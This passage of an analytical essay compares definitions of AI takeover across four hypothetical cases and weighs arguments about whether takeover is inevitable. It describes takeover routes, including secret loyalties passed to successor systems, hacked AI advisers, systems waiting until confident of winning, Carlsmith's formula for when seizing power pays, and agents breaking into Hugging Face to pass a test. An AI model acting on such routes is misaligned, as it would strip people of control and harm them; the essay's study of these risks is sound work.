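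In the lawful-rise case, people keep their rights and have incomes, so at first nobody is incapacitated. But they are just as exposed to the price of land as the people with 200 units. They are probably largely disenfranchised, because AI systems have most of the wealth and hold many of the offices. Bales suggests that a mixed society in which AI systems exercise most of the control might even be just, if the systems had moral status and their greater influence reflected their numbers. But he adds that people still deciding whether to create such systems needn't regard that future as desirable.

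It is harder to judge whether an elected AI minister dominates voters. It resembles the honourable coach as long as voters can dismiss it. If they no longer can, Pettit's view implies that it dominates them, however well it governs. On Bales's definition, we would first have to settle whether the voters' original consent still makes its power legitimate.

Under nominal rule, heads of government are like the company president in one of Dahl's examples. The president announces new policies, and the top officials comply immediately. He seems to be in charge until an investigator discovers that every policy first came from the head of sales. Similarly, suppose a prime minister signs 99% of the laws that an AI system recommends and would otherwise have signed 1% of them. Dahl measures power as the difference between these probabilities, so the system's power over her signature is 0.98, the same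 as Dahl's power over his student Jones in another example. Dahl confined his definition to relations between people, but the arithmetic works just as well for machines.

Humanity is therefore largely disenfranchised under nominal rule, although no law has changed. It is less clear that anyone is dominated, because the AI systems don't threaten anyone and officials may legally overrule them. A patient isn't dominated by her doctor just because she always takes the doctor's advice, but she comes closer to it if she can't understand the diagnosis and can't practically leave. The officials are in roughly that position. Daily life might still be better than it is now.

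In the human coup, the president and his associates dominate everyone else and can incapacitate anyone by cutting off their work, housing or food. Yet humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because thirteen humans still decide the course of civilisation. Everyone else has lost as much political influence as in the seizure case.

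## Is it a takeover if existing institutions survive?

Some writers define takeover by what happens to institutions, such as governments, courts, armies and the laws of property and contract. The narrowest definition covers only AI systems overthrowing these institutions. A wider one also covers AI systems capturing them from inside, lawfully or unlawfully. The widest adds hollowing out, in which institutions keep their form and often their staff but stop responding to people.

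### Overthrow

In an April 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett used the narrowest definition of takeover, which is bringing down governments and other existing institutions "by surprise". He was arguing against the "treacherous turn", the idea that an AI system with bad aims will behave well while it is weak and turn on humanity once it is strong. He thought it more likely that no individual AI would ever be strong enough for such a takeover.

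Barnett expected misaligned systems to join society. They would campaign for legal rights, and once they were legal persons they could take jobs, earn property and trade with people, who would often benefit. He compared them with genetically engineered humans, who might become much cleverer than everyone else and better at deceiving them without necessarily trying to bring down the government.

Overthrow is usually easy to recognise, which is an advantage in a definition. But Barnett's wording is too narrow in some respects. A takeover doesn't have to be a surprise, since an AI army could declare war a year in advance and still conquer the world. It also doesn't have to be the work of one system acting alone. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, says he dislikes the word "takeover" partly because it suggests a single coordinated effort. Many AI systems could escape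 human control separately, for different reasons, and keep fighting and trading with one another while humans lost all their power.

It is also unclear how much of a government has to disappear for a takeover to have happened. In the seizure case, the AI systems order governments to obey, so ministers may stay in office and parliament may still meet. It would be strange to conclude that this was not a takeover. The definition works better if overthrowing a government means ending its authority, even if its institutions survive.

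Barnett's peaceful alternative would change existing institutions too, since AI systems would first need a legal status they lack today. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes the roles they could then play. Kolt imagines a start-up whose founder leaves AI agents to do the research, design a product and approach investors. The agents can break the law, for instance by copying another firm's invention, so in practice they are subject to it. They also use the law when they buy data under a contract or, if courts allow it, sue a supplier who doesn't deliver.

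AI systems can also draft legislation and write opinions like those of judges, and Kolt expects them to help shape the rules that govern AI. An AI system that owns a shop takes part in the existing institution of property, but one that writes the law on AI property can change that institution for its own benefit. Courts and parliaments could keep operating throughout, so a definition of takeover based on overthrow would not cover such a change.

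### Capture

A group captures an institution by gaining control of its offices, forces or procedures and using them for its own ends. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, is the most detailed account of how AI could make this easier, and is mainly about capture by humans. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter has to persuade enough soldiers to change sides.

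Advanced AI could remove that obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. AI developers could give their systems secret loyalties, or keep the most capable ones for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. Forethought is describing AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. The danger from loyal systems also depends mostly on governments and armies deploying them.

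Some routes to a coup use military AI. An army in a hurry might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which to obey when the two conflict. A company's chief executive might order AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on until it reached drones that had passed every army test. Hackers might find a flaw shared by most of a country's military robots because the same company's AI had designed them. A firm with automated factories might secretly build its own drones, so a coup could happen even if the army used no AI. The plotters wouldn't have to control every unit, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough in past coups when they could stop other units from intervening.

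Other routes are closer to ordinary politics. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army's staff consult the same AI adviser. A few officers attempting a coup hack it, and it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. In another, a president has exclusive use of a huge AI workforce. His party wins landslide victories, he takes selected opponents to court, and he stages a cyberattack that the public blames on a foreign power. He then invokes emergency powers and eventually replaces the legislature.

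These are human takeovers, at least at first, because people use the AI systems to seize power, much as they used tanks in earlier coups. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same distinction when it describes the risk of AI takeover as loss of control "to AI systems themselves". The human coup among the four cases therefore isn't an AI takeover.

The line between a human coup and an AI takeover may be hard to apply in practice, because the first could become the second within months. Forethought points out that people plotting a coup might unknowingly use misaligned AI systems, which would help them win and later seize power from them.

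The plotters may also depend heavily on advice from AI. In another of Forethought's scenarios, Nathan Reeves runs a US government project to build superintelligence and worries about what the Pentagon will do with it. His AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He agrees, and eventually his robots surround the White House and he declares himself head of state. If Reeves would have approved almost anything the adviser suggested, then by Dahl's measure the adviser would have a great deal of power over him.

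To find out who has taken over, we would need to know what happens when Reeves's goals conflict with the systems' goals. If he orders the robots to withdraw and they do, he is in charge. But we may not find out until he gives such an order, and he may never want to.

AI systems could use several of these routes to take power for themselves. A misaligned system that designs its successors could try to give them its own goal instead of a chief executive's, and one that is good at hacking could take over drones without a human plotter. In the case where AI systems rise to power lawfully, AI legislators could capture a parliament by winning a majority and using it to make themselves impossible to remove.

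### Hollowing out

Capturing an institution requires someone who wants to control it. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose nearly all their influence even if no AI system wanted power.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why institutions serve people, and AI could weaken both. The first is that people steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions need people to do the work and make the decisions, which gives institutions a reason to keep people reasonably well off. Kulveit and colleagues think the second may matter more, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

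A shop sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because they work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and pay for labour has made up about 60% for over a century. If AI systems do the work, that money will no longer go mainly to workers. Unless governments redistribute it on an unprecedented scale, people will then have less say over what the economy produces. Firms that insist on close human supervision will lose business to firms that don't. Companies and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would make the replacement more likely.

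Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with their communities, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can increasingly create ideas and pass them to one another, so a harmful idea might survive without many human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early, mostly harmless example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

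States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and AI could replace them in all these roles. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law was. An oversight board might need more AI to understand the systems it was supposed to oversee. Citizens could still vote but have little influence over important decisions.

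These institutions can correct one another, as when a government regulates a harmful industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between them can also do damage. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both public policy and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising in favour of more automation, then spend the larger profits on more of both.

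Even a sensible remedy can move the problem from one part of society to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives every citizen an income. This protects people if they lose their wages, but it makes them depend on a government that no longer depends on them for revenue. If the government also protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more control over the government would help limit that power, but it would also let AI-made culture influence the government more, by shaping what voters want.

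None of this requires what the paper calls a "deliberate scheme or power-grab" by AI systems. Each system might do exactly what its user asked. A manager automates an office to keep up with a competitor, a general buys autonomous weapons because a rival state has them, and a lonely person chooses an AI companion over no companion. None of them is trying to disempower humanity. Kulveit and colleagues cite an earlier version of the idea by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which automated companies come to deal mostly with one another because it is faster. Eventually they form a closed loop that needs neither human workers nor customers.

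Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that every feedback in the story makes matters worse. In the story, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although new technologies have often provoked conflict. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise long before it happens.

The objection is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They propose taxes on AI revenue, legal limits on AI ownership and stronger democratic institutions. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since firms and countries that evade them will gain an advantage. Jedlička seems right that they examine the pressure to adopt AI much more closely than the opposition it might provoke. This affects how likely hollowing out is, but hollowing out could still count as a takeover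 if it happened.

Hollowing out counts as an AI takeover, though, only if it leaves AI systems making the decisions that people or their representatives used to make, even if no system was aiming for this. Institutions can also stop responding to people without AI gaining anything, as the flooded courts do in Chin and colleagues' example.

People's loss of control over institutions also comes in degrees, and no government has ever responded perfectly to its people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the change through the share of output that AI produces, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, which roughly indicates whether people can still understand it. These figures would be useful warnings, but none directly measures whether people could reverse a decision.

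Hollowing out can also make a more violent takeover easier later. Carlsmith doesn't count voluntary transfers of power to AI systems as losses of control, but he notes that they make later misbehaviour more effective. He describes a spectrum of cases, from an AI system that escapes a secure laboratory and takes over despite starting with almost no power, to AI systems that turn against people who have already put them in charge of companies, courts and armies. Decades of peaceful hollowing out could therefore be followed by an overthrow that takes only hours.

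### Changing the law first

Gaining power legally may not be enough to rule out a takeover. Barnett's contrast between overthrowing governments and working within the law suggests something like the opposite view, that AI systems take over if they gain power illegally and merely succeed if they gain it legally. But suppose a political party wins an honest election with a majority large enough to amend the constitution. Following the amendment procedure exactly, it extends its own term to forty years, gives the president power to appoint every judge and election official, and lets ministers ban rival parties. Afterwards it obeys every law in force.

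Voters in this country could remove the government in the first year but can't in the third. If a takeover has to be illegal, this doesn't count as one, but whoever writes the law can make almost anything legal before doing it. The result would be the same if the legislators were AI systems elected by humans, as in the lawful-rise case.

A leader may not need new laws. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every critic's taxes, permits and parking fines investigated while leaving his supporters alone. Forethought also warns that building a secret loyalty into an AI system may not technically be illegal, and recommends prohibiting it separately.

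*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that law and the state neither create nor authorize the power of autonomous AI, and that AI may sometimes bypass the state altogether. This fits the nominal-rule case, where no statute requires the prime minister to accept the AI system's advice and she breaks no law by accepting it every time. The claim seems too strong for the lawful rise, where AI systems depend on courts to protect their property and on election rules to confirm them in office.

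Illegality is still a warning sign of a takeover and an obstacle to one. Soldiers and civil servants have a reason to refuse an illegal order, and Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law so that they would refuse too. But the obstacle disappears once a regime can change the law before giving the order.

A better test is whether the people affected could still reverse the change through a procedure that the new rulers don't control. The imaginary party passed this test on election day but failed it after amending the constitution. Kolt suggests that humans and AI systems may end up reshaping the law together, which he calls legal coevolution. Under this test, that would be cooperation if humans could still repeal what the AI systems had helped to write, but would look much more like capture if they couldn't. Whether a lawful capture could be morally acceptable is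 a separate question.

### The definitions compared

The table applies seven definitions to the four cases: two based on control, two on power and three on institutions. The first definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Carlsmith's definition covers only "rogue" systems, which seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended. Bales requires AI systems to seize power in a way that disempowers humans, while the broader power definition applies however they gained it. Under the institutional definitions, AI systems must themselves overthrow or capture the institutions, or make the decisions in hollowed-out ones.

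| AI takeover means that... | Seizure | Lawful rise | Nominal rule | Human coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Yes | If AI officials and owners could defy a vote | Yes | No |
| Rogue AI systems become the dominant actors (Carlsmith) | Yes | No | No, unless they later go rogue | No |
| AI systems seize power and disempower humans (Bales) | Yes | No | No | No |
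| AI systems hold most power, however they got it | Yes | Yes | Yes by influence, no by ownership | No |
| AI systems overthrow institutions | Yes | No | No | No, people do |
| AI systems capture institutions from inside | Yes, by force | If voters can no longer remove them | No, unless they pursue their own ends | No, people do |
| Institutions keep their form but stop responding to people | Yes, if they survive | If AI officials and owners could defy a vote | Yes | No, a few people decide |

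All the definitions can count the seizure case as an AI takeover, and none counts the human coup. They disagree about the lawful rise and nominal rule, and they can't all be ranked from strict to lenient. A definition based on ownership counts the lawful rise, where AI systems have most of the wealth, but not nominal rule, where they own nothing. A definition based on whether institutions respond to people may do the reverse, provided voters in the lawful rise can still get their way.

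Two people can therefore expect the same future and still appear to disagree about how dangerous AI is. Suppose both think that existing institutions will probably rule in name only and that violence is unlikely. If one defines takeover as overthrowing those institutions and the other defines it as hollowing them out, the first might put the chance of an AI takeover at 2% and the second at 60%.

The word "takeover" is still useful for any change that leaves AI systems with the power or control that humans now hold, but a speaker who uses it this broadly should say whether AI systems or the people commanding them end up in charge, and whether they get there by force, by law or because everyone else gradually stops making decisions. The speaker should also name the institutions involved and say whether people could take the power back. For example, "AI will take over by 2060" leaves all of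 this open, while other people can check and dispute the claim that "by 2060, AI systems will lawfully own most of the world's wealth, and no election will be able to change that."

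## Is an AI takeover inevitable?

People who call an AI takeover inevitable can mean several things. The strongest claim is that it will happen whatever anyone does. A weaker claim is that a takeover is likely if someone builds superintelligence, which leaves open whether anyone will. People may also mean that no single company or country could prevent a takeover with measures it would be willing to take, though many acting together might. Similarly, a trawler owner who stops fishing to save the cod leaves more fish for the other boats, and the cod disappear anyway, but all the owners together could agree on a quota.

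"If we don't build it, someone else will" is a reason to think that one company can't prevent a takeover by stopping, but it doesn't show that a takeover will happen even if everyone tries to stop it.

The argument also depends on the kind of takeover. Leonard Dung argues that AI systems will take power from people. Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize argue that competition will lead people to automate all work, after which people might hand power to AI systems.

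### Dung's argument for seizure

In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung reaches the conclusion that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He means that humans will never again be able to determine their own future, and he thinks extinction is the most likely way for this to happen. He has five premises:

1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI that could permanently disempower it.
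2. If humanity is able to build such AI, someone will build it.
3. If someone builds such AI, at least one system with this ability will be misaligned.
4. If so, at least one misaligned system with this ability will try to disempower humanity.
5. If such a system tries, it will succeed by 2100.

Dung supports the first premise mainly with the record of language models, which have improved at almost everything as developers have made them larger and trained them on more data. He supports the second by pointing to the money and military advantage that powerful AI would bring, and to how technology spreads. Because computing power gets cheaper and good algorithms are hard to keep secret, many companies and governments will be able to build a dangerous system soon after the first laboratory can, and eventually perhaps small groups of citizens will too.

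This spread also supports the third premise, because each of these builders would have to align its system at the first attempt. The fourth relies on instrumental convergence. A system whose goals people would object to has a reason to make sure they can't interfere. Apart from its date, the last premise is nearly true by definition, because when Dung says that a system could disempower humanity, he means that it would succeed if it tried.

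Dung invites readers to put their own probabilities on the premises. Suppose a reader gives each of the first four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, and treats the fifth as certain. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. With 90% instead of 80%, it is about 66%. So a reader can find every premise very plausible and still think that they probably aren't all true. Dung treats the result as a minimum, since humanity could also lose power in other ways, for example if someone released a hostile system on purpose.

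Despite his conclusion, Dung doesn't think disempowerment is inevitable. He recommends alignment research, regulation and international cooperation, which would be pointless if disempowerment were certain. His second premise assumes that companies and states put a lot of effort into building powerful AI and too little into stopping it.

He does think AI would be harder to stop than nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes a large project that other countries can detect, bombs contribute little to economic growth, and nobody doubts that they are dangerous. Even so, more countries have acquired them despite international agreements against their spread.

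A smaller disaster might frighten people into stopping in time. Dung doubts we can count on this, because a system able to do great damage might also be clever enough to wait until it was confident of winning. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that some warnings will come, but the agents involved were trying to pass a test. A system planning a takeover would have more reason to stay quiet.

### Does it prove too much?

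Barnett objected in a 2024 online discussion that Dung's case for the fourth premise "proves too much". If powerful agents naturally try to take over the world unless their goals exactly match everyone else's, large countries should be trying to do so all the time.

Barnett thinks powerful groups refrain from attacking weaker ones more because of what they would lose in a war than because of conscience. Shared human values may also hold countries back, but he thinks strangers share one another's values only partly, and that AI systems trained on human writing could share them partly too. He also doesn't accept that human groups hold back only because they are too weak to conquer others. The people who control 99% of the world's wealth could conquer everyone else if they united, but they have never had a common plan, and AI systems may not have one either.

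He added that strength is relative. A gun gives its owner little power in a town where everyone has one, and a very intelligent system may have little advantage in a world full of them.

Dung was largely unpersuaded by the comparison with humans. He replied that an agent would plausibly try to take control if it were unified, strong enough to win and completely indifferent to everyone else, but he finds the outcome hard to predict if AI systems are less united or less indifferent. This is a large concession, because his first three premises don't establish that any system will be unified and indifferent. The third premise is only that a capable system will be misaligned, which Dung defines as not trying to do what its designers want. The difference between what the system tries to do and what they want could be small, as with the scheduling program that books too many meetings.

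Wei Dai pointed out a weakness in Barnett's appeal to peace among humans. Economists still disagree about why wars happen, even though both sides would usually do better by settling. One possible cause is overconfidence. If AI systems think they have a 99% chance of winning and humans think their own chance is 50%, the AI systems may demand nearly everything while the humans insist on half. Humans might also refuse a fair offer because nothing guarantees that the AI systems would honour it once they were stronger. Barnett accepted that such a war was plausible, by which he meant a chance of more than about 10%, but not that it was the default outcome.

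### When would a takeover be worth trying?

An AI system that would like to rule the world might still have good reasons not to try. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) identifies five factors in the choice: how much the system values its best option that doesn't involve a takeover, how much it would value the world it ended up ruling, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way (such as lying or killing), how likely it is to succeed, and how bad it would find failure.

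We can turn this into a simple sum. Let B be the value to the system of its best peaceful option, and F the value of a failed takeover. Let T be the value of a successful one, after subtracting whatever the system dislikes about the means, and let p be the chance of success. A takeover is worth attempting if

p × T + (1 − p) × F > B

which, as long as T is greater than F, is the same as

p > (B − F) / (T − F)

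Suppose an AI system values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it can get an outcome worth 90 peacefully, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it can get only 10 peacefully, any chance above 10% is enough.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments, such as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, mostly avoid this calculation by assuming that an AI system could take over easily and by many routes. If success is almost certain, the system can ignore the consequences of failure, and if there are many routes, it can find one that avoids anything it refuses to do. A system trained not to kill, for example, might find a method that doesn't count as killing by its own definition. Under these assumptions, even a slight preference for ruling the world would be enough to motivate a takeover.

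Bostrom imagined a system that aims to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose the system is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, and that after a failed takeover humans would switch the system off and destroy the paperclip. A takeover with a 99% chance of success would then reduce the chance that the paperclip exists from 99.9% to 99%, so the system would do better not to attempt it.

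A successful takeover would also be worth less to an AI system if it destroyed much of what there was to rule, just as most people would rather be given a flourishing kingdom than destroy one and govern the ruins. A system that needed allies would have to share what it gained with other systems, which might have quite different goals.

Carlsmith is also wary of reasoning from what most possible goals would lead to, as Dung does when he says that only a small fraction of them involve human wellbeing. In an example Carlsmith credits to Ben Garfinkel, most ways of arranging car parts don't make a working car, but carmakers don't arrange the parts at random, so this is no reason to expect a particular car to fail. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether AI developers can shape their systems' goals well enough for the comparison to hold.

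People can influence every term in the sum. Better security makes success less likely, training can make a system more reluctant to lie or do harm, and people can offer it more for cooperating. One reader of Carlsmith's post doubted that such offers would work, because they expected AI systems to share almost no values with humans and so to care very little about anything humans would let them have. In the extreme case, B and F are both 0, and any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile.

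Barnett, commenting on the same post, gave a reason B might be higher. He argued that even a system that cared only about paperclips could sell its labour and legally buy a huge number of them. He added that a takeover could be easy and still not be worthwhile, if the system would lose more than it gained. But the system could buy paperclips only if people let it earn and keep money, so the peaceful option that makes seizure less attractive looks a lot like the start of the lawful rise.

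Carlsmith thinks the situation would be extremely frightening if an AI system could take over easily and in many ways, and he doesn't claim that a takeover would always be difficult. But weaker systems may come first, and people could use them to improve security and alignment research. He is more hopeful about preventing any single system from becoming that powerful than about preventing many systems with different values from joining forces.

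In the seizure case, the AI copies could take control in a weekend because armies, banks and electricity grid operators had already rented them. Those customers could have chosen not to. So if someone builds superintelligence, whether a takeover is likely depends partly on what people allow it to run.

### The argument for full automation

A peaceful handover doesn't require any AI system to want power. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI will eventually do virtually all human jobs because of physical constraints and economic incentives that people can't change. They compare humanity to a stream that eventually reaches the valley floor despite any barriers in its way.

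They begin by claiming that people discover technologies rather than choose them. Each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, and once the earlier ones exist, the next soon follows. Their main evidence is that different people keep inventing the same things. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that now produces the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for nearly identical telephones.

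Whole societies converge too. When the Spanish reached Mexico, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they also had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army. As a more recent example, Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

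The next step is competition. AI could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so a country that refused to use it would quickly fall behind. Using AI only to help human workers wouldn't last either, because the humans would limit how much work gets done. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

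Nuclear power and human cloning seem to be counterexamples. The United States nearly gave up nuclear power, and the world has refrained from cloning humans. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power is easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar cost. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, since no conventional weapon is a close substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. They accept that cloning looks like an exception, but say that it would take decades or even centuries to give a country much of an advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

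They also list technology controls that failed. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but couldn't stop Protestantism from spreading. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, which spread over the internet anyway.

The simultaneous inventions are much stronger evidence that no single actor can prevent a technology than that many actors together can't. If Hall had become a farmer, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But both inventors were looking for a cheap process in countries that allowed them to use it, so their success doesn't show what would have happened if governments had agreed to forbid the search.

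Nuclear weapons are a mixed example as well. States failed to prevent their spread, but the number of warheads has fallen sharply since the Cold War, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. This restraint matters because a handover would require people not only to invent powerful AI but also to put it in charge of firms, armies and ministries, and keep it there.

### Have people steered technology?

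Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* replies to the essay point by point. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance whom to save. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI models that work for individual people, so he, like Barnett, has a commercial interest in this dispute.

Drago gives examples of useful technologies that people neglected or lost. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but not on carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals, but Drago points out that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas loaded goods onto llamas without making them pull carts. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer to track the heavens in the second century BC, and nothing as complex appeared again until at least the 14th century AD. *No True Scotland* collects similar surprises from premodern societies. These cases suggest that technology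 could have developed in more ways than we tend to assume. It is less clear how far this applies to a world in which rivals can see and copy what works within months.

Drago's example of renewable energy is more relevant. Solar and wind power were once too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. Governments subsidised them because of the damage coal and oil were doing, engineers kept improving them, and they can now compete on cost. Barnett and colleagues treat whether a substitute exists as a fact about a technology, but people created this substitute because they disliked fossil fuels. This took decades, and the world still burns a great deal of coal.

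He hopes people can do the same for AI by building systems that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. These might include a personal model that learns what one worker knows, or narrow tools that are superhuman at a single scientific task. Workers who fear automation would pay for these systems, but only while they have incomes, so Drago thinks people have to start building them now. But as in the cleaning example, wherever the human is the slowest part of the process, a firm can save money by removing the human, however good the tools are. Drago admits he can't guarantee success.

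He also complains that nobody could prove the Mechanize view wrong. If a technology never arrives, its defenders can say that it offered no decisive advantage, or that we haven't waited long enough. This is a fair criticism of any prediction that something will happen "eventually". But the view's defenders could make it testable by naming a technology and a date, as in "by 2070, machines will do 95% of the paid work in every large economy".

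Drago finds it ironic that Mechanize recruits engineers to bring about full automation, which it calls inevitable, and compares this to Marx writing a pamphlet to start a revolution he thought was inevitable. But Mechanize's position is consistent, because Barnett and colleagues accept that people can affect when full automation arrives, and they want it sooner.

### From losing work to losing power

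Full automation would not in itself be a takeover, because people who don't work can still be powerful, as many landlords and shareholders are. If humans own all the machines, they also own the income the machines produce.

They may need that income badly. In an article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed that human wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

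But owning capital may not protect people's power for long. Rapid growth tends to create new kinds of wealth, and the owners of the old kinds don't automatically get a share. Before the industrial revolution, landowning aristocrats had most of Europe's capital and controlled its politics. They could have bought the factories and railways, yet industrialists who started with much less overtook them. Investors today can spread their money across large listed companies, but they can't buy a piece of every start-up, where much of the growth may happen.

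Humans would also have to capture all the new wealth to keep their share of the total. An AI system that understands a new market better than its investors do could keep some of the profit for itself. Suppose that, without any theft, AI systems end up with a tenth of what humans would otherwise own each time the economy doubles. After seven doublings, the economy is 128 times its original size and humans are about 61 times richer, but their share of the wealth has fallen from 100% to about 48%. After 22 doublings, their share is below 10%.

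The calculation assumes that AI systems can keep what they earn, which in the lawful-rise case requires parliaments to give them property rights. Competition pushes firms to automate but puts much less pressure on anyone to grant those rights, since a firm that buys a robot wants the robot's profits for itself. That pressure could grow if AI systems worked better when they had something to gain, but the case for full automation doesn't show that they would.

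Owners could also lose control without losing any property. Shareholders know much less about a company than its managers do, and they usually step in only when something has gone badly wrong. If AI systems ran companies faster than any human could follow, their human owners could have little influence over what the companies did. This would be a form of nominal rule and wouldn't require any change in the law. Full automation therefore seems to lead more directly to nominal rule than to the lawful rise.

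Human political power might last longer than human economic power, because voters could tax and regulate AI-run companies. Whether they could keep doing so depends on how much influence citizens lose over their governments in the way that Kulveit and his colleagues describe. Each step from automation to takeover needs its own argument, because machines could do all the work without owning or governing anything.

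### Competition, coordination and delay

Kulveit hopes that humanity will learn to coordinate, partly because some people are trying to build technology that would help. He argues that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. One critic replied that reaching that point might take 100 or 500 years, while the problems with AI will arrive in 10 to 50.

That seems right if all of humanity has to change first. But Barnett himself told Dung that large companies and governments would develop the most capable AI, because small groups lack the resources. If he is right, slowing development would require an agreement among a limited number of organisations and states, which would be hard but much easier than transforming civilisation. If Dung is right that more groups will be able to build such systems as computing gets cheaper, the agreement will become harder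 to reach each year.

A middle position between determinism and free choice is that the answer depends on the scale. Within one company or one decade, people choose what to build and how to use it. Over longer periods, military and economic competition determines which of those choices last. States with weaker weapons lose wars or copy their rivals, and firms with higher costs go out of business. Japan's rulers largely closed their country to foreigners in the 1630s and were free to fall behind European military technology for two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853.

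On this position, determinism depends on how strong the competition is. Rivals can sometimes agree not to compete in a certain way, and enforce the agreement. Competition also doesn't necessarily favour AI rule. If companies do better the less they supervise their AI systems, competition will tend to remove supervision. But if unsupervised systems often ruin their owners or break into other companies, companies that keep people involved may do better. We don't yet know how large either effect will be.

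Delay could be valuable even if people can't change the final result. If a flood is certain to reach a town, a two-year delay still gives residents time to build a levee or move. People could use a delay in AI to study alignment and decide what AI systems may own or control. Barnett and colleagues give little weight to the example of human cloning because the world has refrained from it for only about a generation, but a generation would be a very long delay for AI.

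Barnett's main objection to delaying AI is that faster progress will lead to medical advances that could save billions of lives. He also doubts that a pause would make a violent takeover much less likely. Neither argument shows that delay is impossible.

### What can a pause show?

AI companies sometimes hold back. OpenAI delayed some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. This shows that competition doesn't always force a company to press on, but Barnett and colleagues never claimed that it did. OpenAI also had legal and commercial reasons to act, as well as safety reasons, because its agents had broken into another firm. We would learn more from a pause that required a company to give up something it badly wanted to keep, such as its lead over a rival.

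A pause by one company may also do little to slow the field. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for three months while the rival continues at its usual speed. The pause then delays the most advanced AI by at most two months. If a company in third place stops, the most advanced AI isn't delayed at all. These figures would be different if rivals relied on the leader's discoveries, or if they followed its example and stopped too.

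A pause would show that people could prevent a takeover together only if it included the main rivals, applied to newcomers, and held when one participant could gain a lot by cheating. A pause in training might prevent a seizure by keeping a dangerous system from existing, but it would do much less about nominal rule, because companies and governments could keep handing decisions to the AI systems they already had.

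When a company ends a pause, competition may not have forced it to, because it may have fixed the fault that led to the pause. If it resumes with the fault unfixed because a rival is catching up, that is evidence that one company can't keep up a pause alone, but the competing companies might still have stopped if they had all agreed to.

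## What do imperial conquest and colonial rule show?

Barnett and his co-founders use the Aztecs as evidence that societies with no contact invent the same things. Other writers on AI focus on the Spanish conquest. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later the Aztec capital was in ruins. If a few hundred people could bring down an empire of millions, perhaps AI systems could also defeat opponents with far more people and resources. The empires that followed are among the best-documented examples of one society ruling another, so they also offer evidence about how the losers of a takeover might fare.

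### Three small forces

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) compares three European conquerors of the early 16th century. He finds the cases suggestive but warns that he is not a historian and that they prove nothing about AI.

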